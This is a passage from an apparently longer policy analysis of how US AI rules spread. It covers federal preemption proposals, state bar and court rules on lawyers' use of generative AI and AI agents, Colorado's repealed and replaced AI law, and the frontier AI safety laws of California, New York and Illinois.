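Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, led work on the June draft, which they called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported immediate opposition from AI safety groups. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor under state legislation into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its preemption clause would make it do more harm than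 good.

The FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft, has a narrower clause aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and similar statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

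Less is known about the Senate's plan. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and notes that the negotiators had published no text.

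Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). In July, Trahan had proposed barring new state duties in the bill's three areas. But the revised plan she published on November 19 calls for "floor preemption", which lets states go further than the federal law. A ceiling would prevent them from doing so. By December she was describing state guardrails as a blueprint for building public trust.

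A federal floor would be hard to apply to a state law that is stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. If Congress required audits and a state did not, but the state required faster incident reports, someone would have to decide whether the state's law counted as "more protective".

A floor will also be difficult to pass. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A ceiling would now need Democratic support. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could bring a federal standard. That seems right. Members of both parties want rules on catastrophic risk, so a deal is possible, but until there is one, states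 can keep legislating while the executive branch tries to deter them.

### Why lawyers' conduct rules are less exposed

Almost none of this pressure applies to the duty of technology competence. The ABA's comment doesn't mention AI, so it is hard to call it an AI law. The House draft and the FRONTIER Act target companies that build models, while a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot only uses one. Even a conduct rule that named AI would probably fall within the exceptions for use and deployment.

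Federal funding threats may also have less effect on these rules because state supreme courts make them. Threatening to withhold a state's broadband money puts pressure on its governor and legislature, who may drop or soften a bill to keep the money. Judges do not run the broadband programme, and a governor has little say over a comment to the rules of professional conduct.

In *American Bar Association v. FTC* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's attempt to apply the privacy rules for financial institutions to lawyers. The court found that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to regulate a profession that states traditionally govern.

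Federal law can still override state rules for lawyers. In 1977 the US Supreme Court struck down Arizona's ban on lawyers advertising their prices because it violated the First Amendment, even though the state's high court had adopted the ban. Rules that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI in court papers may be the most vulnerable of the AI rules for lawyers, because Trump's order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A First Amendment challenge would still be difficult, because courts have long decided what the papers filed with them must contain.

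Insurance rules have a different protection, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the Act, a general federal statute normally does not displace a state's insurance law unless the statute is specifically about insurance. A federal AI law that did not mention insurers might therefore leave the state insurance bulletins on AI in force.

### When rules move upward

Rules can also spread from lower governments to higher ones. Shipan and Volden tested this in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), using the three kinds of smoking policy they later studied in cities. Local laws could make a state law more likely by showing legislators that the policy was workable and popular (a snowball effect), or less likely because the people who most wanted restrictions already had them (a pressure valve effect).

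Local laws encouraged state laws in states where the legislature was more professional, with longer sessions, better pay and more staff, and where health advocates were strong. In other states, local laws did not help and could even reduce the chance of a state law.

Congress has ample staff, and AI safety groups lobby it actively, so by analogy state AI laws should have a snowball effect, making a federal law more likely. The analogy is loose, because Shipan and Volden compared many states and there is only one Congress. State legislatures and Congress also differ in how divided their members are over regulation.

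The text of the federal bills provides more direct evidence of borrowing from the states. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and the same casualty and damage figures as Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. Like Illinois, it would require reports of models that deceive their developers, and large developers would need a yearly independent audit. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the June draft that the draft would "elevate" leading state laws to nationwide standards.

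So the bill would extend the states' rules to the whole country while barring states from adding to them in the same areas. A count of adopting states would not reflect this spread, because it would stay at three even though every large frontier developer in the country would have similar duties. States would keep some role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers.

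Wide adoption by states doesn't guarantee a federal law. When the last two states passed data-breach notification laws in 2018, Congress had not passed a general one. By then, large companies had adapted to the differences between states, and many consumer advocates feared that a federal law would be weaker than the strongest state laws.

### Whether the threats have slowed the states

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to. New York and Illinois completed their frontier AI laws in 2026 despite the warning. Trahan writes that lawmakers across the country are asking how far they can go, "not whether to go at all". She has an interest in saying so, but the two state laws support her claim.

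The three frontier laws are good evidence that federal threats do not stop every state, but they are poor evidence about the states most likely to give way. All three come from states with Democratic governors, who lose little politically by defying a Republican president and may gain from it. Republican governors have more to lose, and none had signed a frontier law by early December 2026. But the Brookings analysis found few AI bills of any kind in states with Republican-leaning electorates, so those states might have held back even without the threats.

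Colorado, which has a Democratic governor, is the clearest sign that federal pressure has had an effect. In May 2026 it replaced its AI Act with a lighter law, before any court had ruled on the suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The suits may have contributed to the change, though the state had its own doubts about the original law.

Trump's order makes a better test possible because it targets some state AI laws, while Trump told his advisers to leave alone laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI. If the threats work, states should have passed fewer of the targeted laws since December 2025, but no fewer laws on the other two subjects. The gap should be widest in Republican states. Comparing subjects within the same state would remove much of the influence of its politics, though public concern about children and chatbots could also have grown for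 other reasons and widened the gap.

Threats of preemption probably deter state legislators less if nothing follows them. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025 and failed to pass it in 2026, so legislators have reason to raise their estimate of q, the chance that a new law survives. Enacted preemption would probably deter them far more, as state preemption of local smoking rules deterred cities in Shipan and Volden's study.

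## AI rules for lawyers since 2023

Since 2023, the courts and bars that adopted the duty of technology competence have had to decide what to tell lawyers about generative AI. This is the closest test of how well the older duty predicts the spread of AI rules, because the profession and most of the rule-makers are the same, and the rule-makers face little federal pressure. One difference is that the ABA gave states wording to adopt in 2012 but has so far issued only an opinion on AI.

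### Ethics opinions

California's bar was one of the first to act. In November 2023 its ethics committee, the Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC), published practical guidance on how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The Florida Bar issued Opinion 24-1 two months later, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026).

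The ABA's ethics committee followed in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, but need not become experts. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for hours worked, even if the task would have taken longer without AI.

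The ABA acted before any state on the competence comment, but California and Florida issued their AI guidance before the ABA's AI opinion, so they could not have been emulating it. Later bars may have been emulating it, and their advice on billing is similar. Law360 reports that Alabama's 2026 opinion urges lawyers to be open with clients about AI so that they don't inflate bills. New York's state bar tells lawyers not to charge for time AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

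These similarities are weak evidence of copying. Cathy Gellis, who has taught courses on AI and legal ethics, points out in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) that nearly every state's conduct rules derive from the ABA's Model Rules of 1983, so the gist of each rule is much the same everywhere. A bar committee that had never seen Opinion 512 (2024) would probably reach the same answer on billing by applying its own state's rule against unreasonable fees. The ABA may therefore have influenced these opinions more through the Model Rules than through Opinion 512.

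In May, Ambrogi wrote on LawNext (2026) that most states that have addressed lawyers' use of AI have done so through ethics opinions. A year-by-year count like the one for the competence comment would be harder to make, because bars give these documents different names and keep replacing them. California's "practical guidance" and New York's "guidelines" serve the same purpose as Florida's "advisory opinion". California replaced its 2023 guidance in May 2026, and Florida is considering a second opinion that deals with AI agents. A count of documents would therefore include California twice, and Florida too if it issues the second opinion. Counting each state only once would avoid this but miss the revisions.

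Alabama's opinion is a reason not to assume that states without the competence comment are generally slow, since a bar can issue advice without waiting for its state's high court.

### Court filing rules

Rules on AI in court papers began with individual judges. In May 2023, days after news broke of the New York brief with invented cases, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote. American courts have since issued more than 100 such orders. A judge can issue one without a committee or a comment period, which helps explain how quickly they multiplied and how much they differ.

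In Florida, differences between court rules meant that a lawyer with cases in two circuits needed a different AI disclosure for each. *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order*, issued by Chief Judge Leah Case of the Seventh Judicial Circuit, required anyone who used generative AI for a filing to disclose it on the face of the document and certify that they had checked the result. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit required a statement naming the AI program, placed at the end of the filing or just above the signature. Both certificates refer to independent verification, but that is ordinary language for a certificate, so it is little evidence that one circuit copied the other.

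On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court replaced these local orders with a statewide rule, effective June 15. Anyone who signs a court filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a hearing. The court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork, and it barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. It acted on its own initiative and invited comments only afterwards.

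The rule does not mention AI, so it covers invented cases from any source, though the court's commentary does mention AI. The rule also binds people who represent themselves.

The number of AI filing rules in Florida fell that June, even as a duty to cite real cases accurately, backed by express sanctions, came to cover every state court. The circuits dropped their orders because the court above them told them to, which is coercion, and not because they had learned that disclosure failed.

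California took the opposite approach to disclosure four months later, when Governor Newsom signed SB 574, a statute on lawyers' use of AI, on September 30, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI, or enter confidential information into a system unless access is limited to people who must protect it. They must take reasonable steps to verify and correct what the AI produces, and tell the court when they have used AI in documents they submit. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) described the disclosure duty the same way when the bill reached the governor.

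| | Florida's rule | California's statute |
|---|---|---|
| Author | State supreme court | Legislature |
| In force | June 15, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Citations in court papers | The signer represents that they exist and are accurate | A lawyer responsible for the paper must have personally verified them |
| People without a lawyer | Covered | The citation provision refers only to attorneys |
| Telling the court about AI use | Courts may not require it locally | Required |

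The two citation rules would cover different mistakes. A lawyer who looks up every case but miscopies one volume number has broken the letter of Florida's rule but complied with California's. Filing ten correct citations without checking any of them would break California's rule but not Florida's. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) quotes lawyers at Holland & Knight, who note that California's requirement applies to every citation, including those from a junior colleague or an earlier brief.

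SB 574 passed both chambers unanimously, according to a Bloomberg Law report in the California State Senate's *In The News*, although a statute is normally harder to adopt than a comment or an opinion. According to the report, the bill codifies guidance from the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, so legislators could start from a text from their own state. They were also regulating lawyers and arbitrators, not AI companies. The vote suggests that resistance to a rule depends more on whom it binds than on whether it is a statute.

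### California's proposed comments

California began trying to put AI into its conduct rules before SB 574 became law and has not finished. In a letter from its executive officer dated August 22, 2025, the state supreme court directed the state bar to consider moving the principles of the bar's 2023 guidance into the comments to the conduct rules. The court also asked the bar to consider guidance on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) include the letter in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, a staff report to the bar's trustees.

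COPRAC approved a first draft covering six rules on March 13, 2026, and took comments until May 4. In response, it rewrote three of the proposals on June 12 and took comments on the new version until August 6. A further comment period runs until January 12, 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. The proposals must then go to the bar's trustees, and the state supreme court makes the final decision.

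The March column below follows the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the June column follows the State Bar's notice for the second round.

| Rule | Proposal in March 2026 | Change in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Names AI as a relevant technology; lawyers must independently review and verify any output they use for a client | Adds a definition of AI; lawyers must exercise judgement over "all aspects" of its use and verify authorities they cite to clients or other parties |
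| 1.4, communication | Lawyers must inform the client when AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the work, its cost or how decisions are made | Lawyers must evaluate what they need to tell the client, given the circumstances |
| 1.6, confidentiality | "Revealing" information includes exposing it to an AI tool where that creates a material risk of misuse | The risk must be "substantial"; lists factors such as data retention, model training and security |
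| 3.3, candour to courts | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and that they have not misstated them or taken them out of context | None |
| 5.1, managers | Managers must make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI | None |
| 5.3, staff | Lawyers must instruct and supervise non-lawyer staff in using technology such as AI | None |

The June draft is less strict on lawyers in two ways. It raises the level of risk at which using an AI tool counts as revealing a secret, and it no longer specifies when a lawyer has to tell a client about AI. Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer, objected to the second change in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (2026). He argued that without a rule on when to disclose, cautious lawyers would disclose every routine use and others would disclose nothing. He proposed a rule almost identical in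 wording to the one COPRAC had removed.

The proposals change only the comments, as Mohebbi and Brewer stress, and under California's Rule 1.0 comments are guidance and not a basis for discipline. LawNext therefore seems to overstate the effect of the March draft when it describes the draft as making AI obligations part of the enforceable rules. The bar can already discipline lawyers who file invented cases, and in April 2026, before any of the new comments existed, it publicised three such matters involving misuse of AI. A comment approved by the supreme court would still be more prominent than a guidance document. The court gave that as its reason in its letter, since it wanted lawyers across the state to know about the guidance.

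### What critics say about AI agents

The supreme court had asked about agents, but the March draft does not mention them. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, called this a deliberate choice and a mistake. An agent told to answer an opposing brief may search, sort and redraft many times before a lawyer sees anything. If the duty to verify "any output" covers only the final document, a lawyer may miss an error made in an earlier step, but if it covers every step, the lawyer has to redo the work and the agent saves no time. Stephens also asked who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight.

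Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers, and his article quotes wording that COPRAC had replaced three weeks earlier. But the new wording does not solve the problem he raises. Morris makes much the same complaint about the phrase "all aspects", which, read literally, could require a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can inspect. Morris would limit the duty to the material aspects of AI use and match the amount of checking to the risk. Firms might also require a lawyer's approval before an AI agent files a document, contacts someone outside the firm or does anything irreversible.

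COPRAC responded by putting agents in the updated guidance instead, which the trustees approved in May. Under the guidance, the more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer owes. Lawyers must not let an agent give legal advice or file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. Guidance is a sensible place for detailed advice on a fast-changing technology, since the bar can revise it without the supreme court. However, leaving agents out of the comments doesn't address the court's concern that lawyers might not be familiar with guidance outside the rules.

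Florida's bar may set stricter limits on AI agents than California. Robert reports that under Florida's proposed opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. California's guidance allows an agent to do much more as long as a lawyer supervises it. Florida's draft also recommends telling clients when they are dealing with an AI program or when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. A bar committee was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring.

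Stephens also predicts that California's approach will spread without other states adopting it. California licenses more lawyers than any other state, and a national law firm may prefer to set up its AI tools once, to meet the strictest state's rules. This would be a California effect among law firms. It seems plausible for confidentiality, because a firm that bars unprotected AI tools in Los Angeles has little reason to permit them in Chicago. It seems less plausible for disclosure, because a firm can easily add a statement to papers for California's courts and leave it off elsewhere.

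### New York's guidelines and the call for a template

On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with 20 guidelines that advise lawyers rather than amend the conduct rules. The guidelines go well beyond the subjects of California's six proposals, with separate guidelines on conflicts of interest, fees, pro bono work, soliciting clients, and AI agents.

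New York's choice is informative because its state bar adopts the comments to the conduct rules itself and could have amended them without persuading a court. The association evidently expected its advice to need revising, since one of the document's recommendations is to approve periodic updates. Twenty guidelines with commentary would also have been hard to fit into the comments.

In a 2026 policy paper, a New York City Bar Association committee called on the ABA to create a national framework on AI within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The paper's central principle is that AI may assist legal work but cannot replace a lawyer's judgement. Few bars would dispute that, and California's statute and Florida's proposed opinion both rest on a similar principle. The states disagree on narrower matters, such as disclosure to courts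 and what AI agents may do. A framework could spread quickly if it left those matters out, but it would then resolve little. If it included them, each state would have something in it to change.

As of early December 2026, the ABA does not appear to have published a proposed amendment on AI. Its earlier commission took about three years to produce the comment on technology competence, although that commission had a much wider brief.

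### The competence duty at the same age

By the end of 2014, two years and four months after the ABA issued its comment on technology competence, 11 states had adopted it. Opinion 512 reached the same age in early December 2026. The clearest example of a state completing a comparable step for AI is Colorado, which added its comment on AI in January 2026. If Colorado is the only one, about 1% of states a year have amended their comments to address AI. A few overlooked amendments would raise that rate several times over, but it would take ten to match the 11 states that had adopted the older duty.

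The rate is about as low as that for compulsory technology training, which also had no ABA template. California shows why a template matters. In Virginia and Texas, the courts approved the competence wording about ten months after the bar groups voted for it. By January 12, 2027, California will have spent ten months consulting on its AI comments without a vote by the trustees. Much of that time has gone into deciding what the text should say, which the ABA had largely done for states in 2012 for the competence wording.

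Another possible explanation is that most states have less need of an AI comment. The 41 states with the duty of technology competence already tell lawyers to understand relevant technology, and an ethics opinion can explain how that applies to chatbots. An ABA amendment would help separate the two explanations. Adoptions should jump within two or three years of the ABA's vote if states have been waiting for a text to adopt, whereas many states will ignore the new comment if they think the existing one is enough.

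California has moved faster on AI than it did on the competence comment, which it adopted six years after its bar first relied on the wording. If the supreme court approves the AI comments during 2027, they will come between three and just over four years after the first guidance.

Filing rules spread faster than either version of the comment, but a count of judges' orders is not comparable with a count of states, because each order may bind only the people who appear before one judge and most American judges have issued none. A fairer comparison would count the states whose highest court or legislature has set a rule for every state court. Florida gained such a rule in June 2026, three years after Judge Starr's order, and California's statute will impose one on lawyers in January.

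## Whether early adopters set lasting baselines

Some early rules, such as the AI disclosure orders of Florida's circuit courts, have little lasting influence. Others do last, and later lawmakers start from them. Such a rule is a baseline if it passes three tests:

- The first adopter keeps the rule and puts it into force.
- Later adopters reuse its core terms, meaning its main duty and the definitions that determine who must follow it.
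- Later changes build on the rule instead of replacing it.

California's 2002 data-breach law passes all three tests. It originally covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or financial account details, and many other states started from that list. California later added medical information and online passwords, and other states made similar additions.

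The second test is the hardest to apply, because two laws can use the same vocabulary but require different things. It helps to ask what a company would have to do differently under the later text.

### Consumer privacy laws

In June 2018 California became the first state to pass a broad consumer privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put his own privacy measure on the November ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law in time. Legislators passed one in about a week. It let Californians see the data a company held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

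California has kept that law. Voters expanded it in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it. New regulations under the law will cover automated decisions from January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

By the end of 2025, 19 states had broad privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's, which mainly applies to very large companies. Virginia was the second state to pass one, in March 2021. The 17 states that followed chose Virginia's approach over California's on all these points:

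| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Company that decides how to use the data | "Business" | "Controller" |
| Company that handles the data on its behalf | "Service provider" | "Processor" |
| Data about employees and job applicants | Covered since 2023 | Excluded |
| Consumers' right to sue | After some data breaches | None |

Virginia's privacy law, the main template for American privacy laws, came largely from a bill that Washington state's legislature had debated since 2019 and never passed. The bill's terms "controller" and "processor" came from EU privacy law.

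Companies had reason to prefer this text because it ruled out lawsuits by consumers and because multinational companies already knew its terms from Europe. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had given a draft of the bill to its sponsor, Virginia state senator David Marsden.

Virginia's early influence can't have come from evidence of how its law worked in practice. Colorado, Utah and Connecticut passed their laws in 2021 and 2022, before Virginia's took effect in January 2023. They chose Virginia's text over California's, which had been in force since January 2020. They may still have learned something from California, for instance that companies found its law hard to follow.

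California's privacy law set a baseline for the consumer rights in the later laws, though not for their wording. Every later law includes some version of the rights to see data, delete it and stop its sale. California also required companies to honour a browser setting that opts users out of the sale of their data, and about a dozen states now do the same.

States have also modified Virginia's text. Maryland's 2024 law, for example, uses the same basic vocabulary but bans the sale of sensitive data, which Virginia allows with consent.

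### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado's AI law failed the first test because the state repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It would have applied to AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by using such AI.

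In his signing statement, Polis expressed "reservations" about the law's effect on innovation and competition, the public radio station KUNC (2026) reports. Five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, later pressed for a delay. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, and quoted Polis's reservations in its complaint. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises the company's four claims. xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins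 Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

Three days later, a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Legislators introduced a replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

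The rewrite was already under way when xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have hurried the legislature. A working group that Polis had convened published its proposal on March 17, more than three weeks before the suit.

The table compares the two laws.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | A "substantial factor" | It must "materially influence" the decision |
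| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Telling people when the technology is used and explaining its role in decisions that go against them |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

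Lawyers disagree about how much Colorado gave up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) emphasises the dropped duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the law firm Mintz takes a more favourable view and considers the "materially influence" test broader than the old one. Under that test, the law can cover a tool that ranks applicants even if a person makes the final choice.

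The 2024 law would have required, for example, a large landlord whose software scores rental applicants to run a risk programme, assess the software's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under the replacement, the landlord must post a notice and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the software's role. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. If the software rejects too many Black applicants, only other anti-discrimination laws address the problem.

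The new law therefore dropped the main duty but kept much of the structure. Both laws divide responsibility between developers and deployers, and both apply to "consequential decisions". The new law covers seven of the original eight areas, leaving out legal services. A baseline in one field can also supply terms for another. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes its definition of personal data and its procedure for correcting mistakes from Colorado's privacy law, one of the 17 that followed Virginia's.

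#### Rulemaking and the continuing lawsuit

The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for adopting rules on explanations and human review. Weiser's department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber objected that this promise would not bind him. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

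Companies may have longer than the January date suggests. The April court order also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The article is weak evidence, though, because Mills also writes that the new law requires impact assessments, which the legislature had removed.

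#### Who copied the 2024 law

No other state had enacted Colorado's model by the time Colorado repealed it. Virginia came closest when its legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it. An early version of a Texas bill also included a duty of reasonable care, but the law that Texas passed in June 2025 mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building AI with the intent to discriminate.

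Colorado's drafters had relied heavily on a Connecticut bill, which failed in May 2024. Colorado was the first state to enact the text, although it originated in another state, as the text of Virginia's privacy law had. Connecticut passed a different AI act in June 2026. Mills reports that it covers automated hiring tools, companion chatbots and other subjects.

California's new regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's replacement law, but they cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a trained manager studies a computer's ranking of job applicants along with other evidence and has authority to reject the ranking, California's rules would not cover the system. Colorado's law probably would if the ranking affected the outcome.

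Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that the repealed law was central to federal efforts against state AI laws. Federal officials may use it as a warning to other states, though those states can no longer copy it as a working model.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

The frontier laws are much more similar to one another. The table draws on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

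| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028 |
| Computing power used to train the model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
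| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report before releasing a new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
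| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three laws have the same thresholds, so they cover almost exactly the same companies. They also require the same central document, a framework in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This case passes the second test much more clearly than California's privacy law does.

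The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by their spending on computing power and set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. New York later aligned the bill with California's by adopting its revenue threshold, and cut both penalties by 90%, but kept its own 72-hour deadline.

Illinois then borrowed from both states. Its deadline and penalties match New York's, while its whistleblower protections extend California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* says that New York's law has no such protections, though another law firm's summary lists them as common to all three. If a fourth state copies Illinois, it will copy California's thresholds along with New York's deadline, so the first adopter's influence will vary by provision.

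#### What Illinois added

Advocates had tried and failed to put compulsory audits in the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the law requires the developer to publish. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

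The auditor mainly judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement that it follow its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass its audit. But Illinois's audit requirement still builds on California's approach, because without a framework there would be much less to audit.

On September 9, 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Unlike Illinois's law, which specifies who must have an audit, these laws regulate the auditors. California's legislature had been considering SB 813 since 2025, so Illinois did not prompt it.

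California's frontier law passes all three tests so far. Its pass on the first test is provisional because the law had been in force for only 11 months by early December 2026.

### Whether three states make a national standard

Several observers think these laws already work as a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine takes a similar view. The laws apply to anyone whose models are available to users in the three states, which includes every major developer. Developers also have good reason to run one compliance programme for all three states.

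OpenAI has adopted this view. In 2024 it warned that a stricter California bill would drive engineers away, but it endorsed the Illinois bill and described state-led standards as "reverse federalism". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

If a national standard emerges this way, it will follow the strictest state on each point. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at noon on March 1, 2027, and no one is in imminent danger. Its report is due by noon on March 4 in New York and Illinois but not until March 16 in California. A company with a single procedure would use the earlier date everywhere, so it would apply New York's deadline within California's framework.

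An obvious objection is that three states are only 6% of the total. All three also have Democratic governors and legislatures. The Illinois vote is some evidence of wider appeal, since the House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so. But Republican legislators there could not have blocked the bill, so their votes are weak evidence of what a Republican majority elsewhere would do.

The small number of companies also weakens the evidence. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With so few companies involved, three large states can change an entire industry's behaviour without any other state acting. That supports the claim of a national standard, but it also gives other legislatures less reason to pass their own laws.

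The people making the claim also stand to benefit from it. Law firms sell advice on complying with these laws, and OpenAI would benefit from a common standard that it already meets. Supporting these laws costs a large developer little, since the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Federal preemption could end the states' role, but their core terms might survive, since the bills in Congress already borrow several of them. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A federal standard without such audits that did not preempt state law might therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

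On present evidence, the three laws probably set a national minimum for what large developers do, but they are much weaker evidence that most states will eventually pass such laws.

### How policies change as they spread

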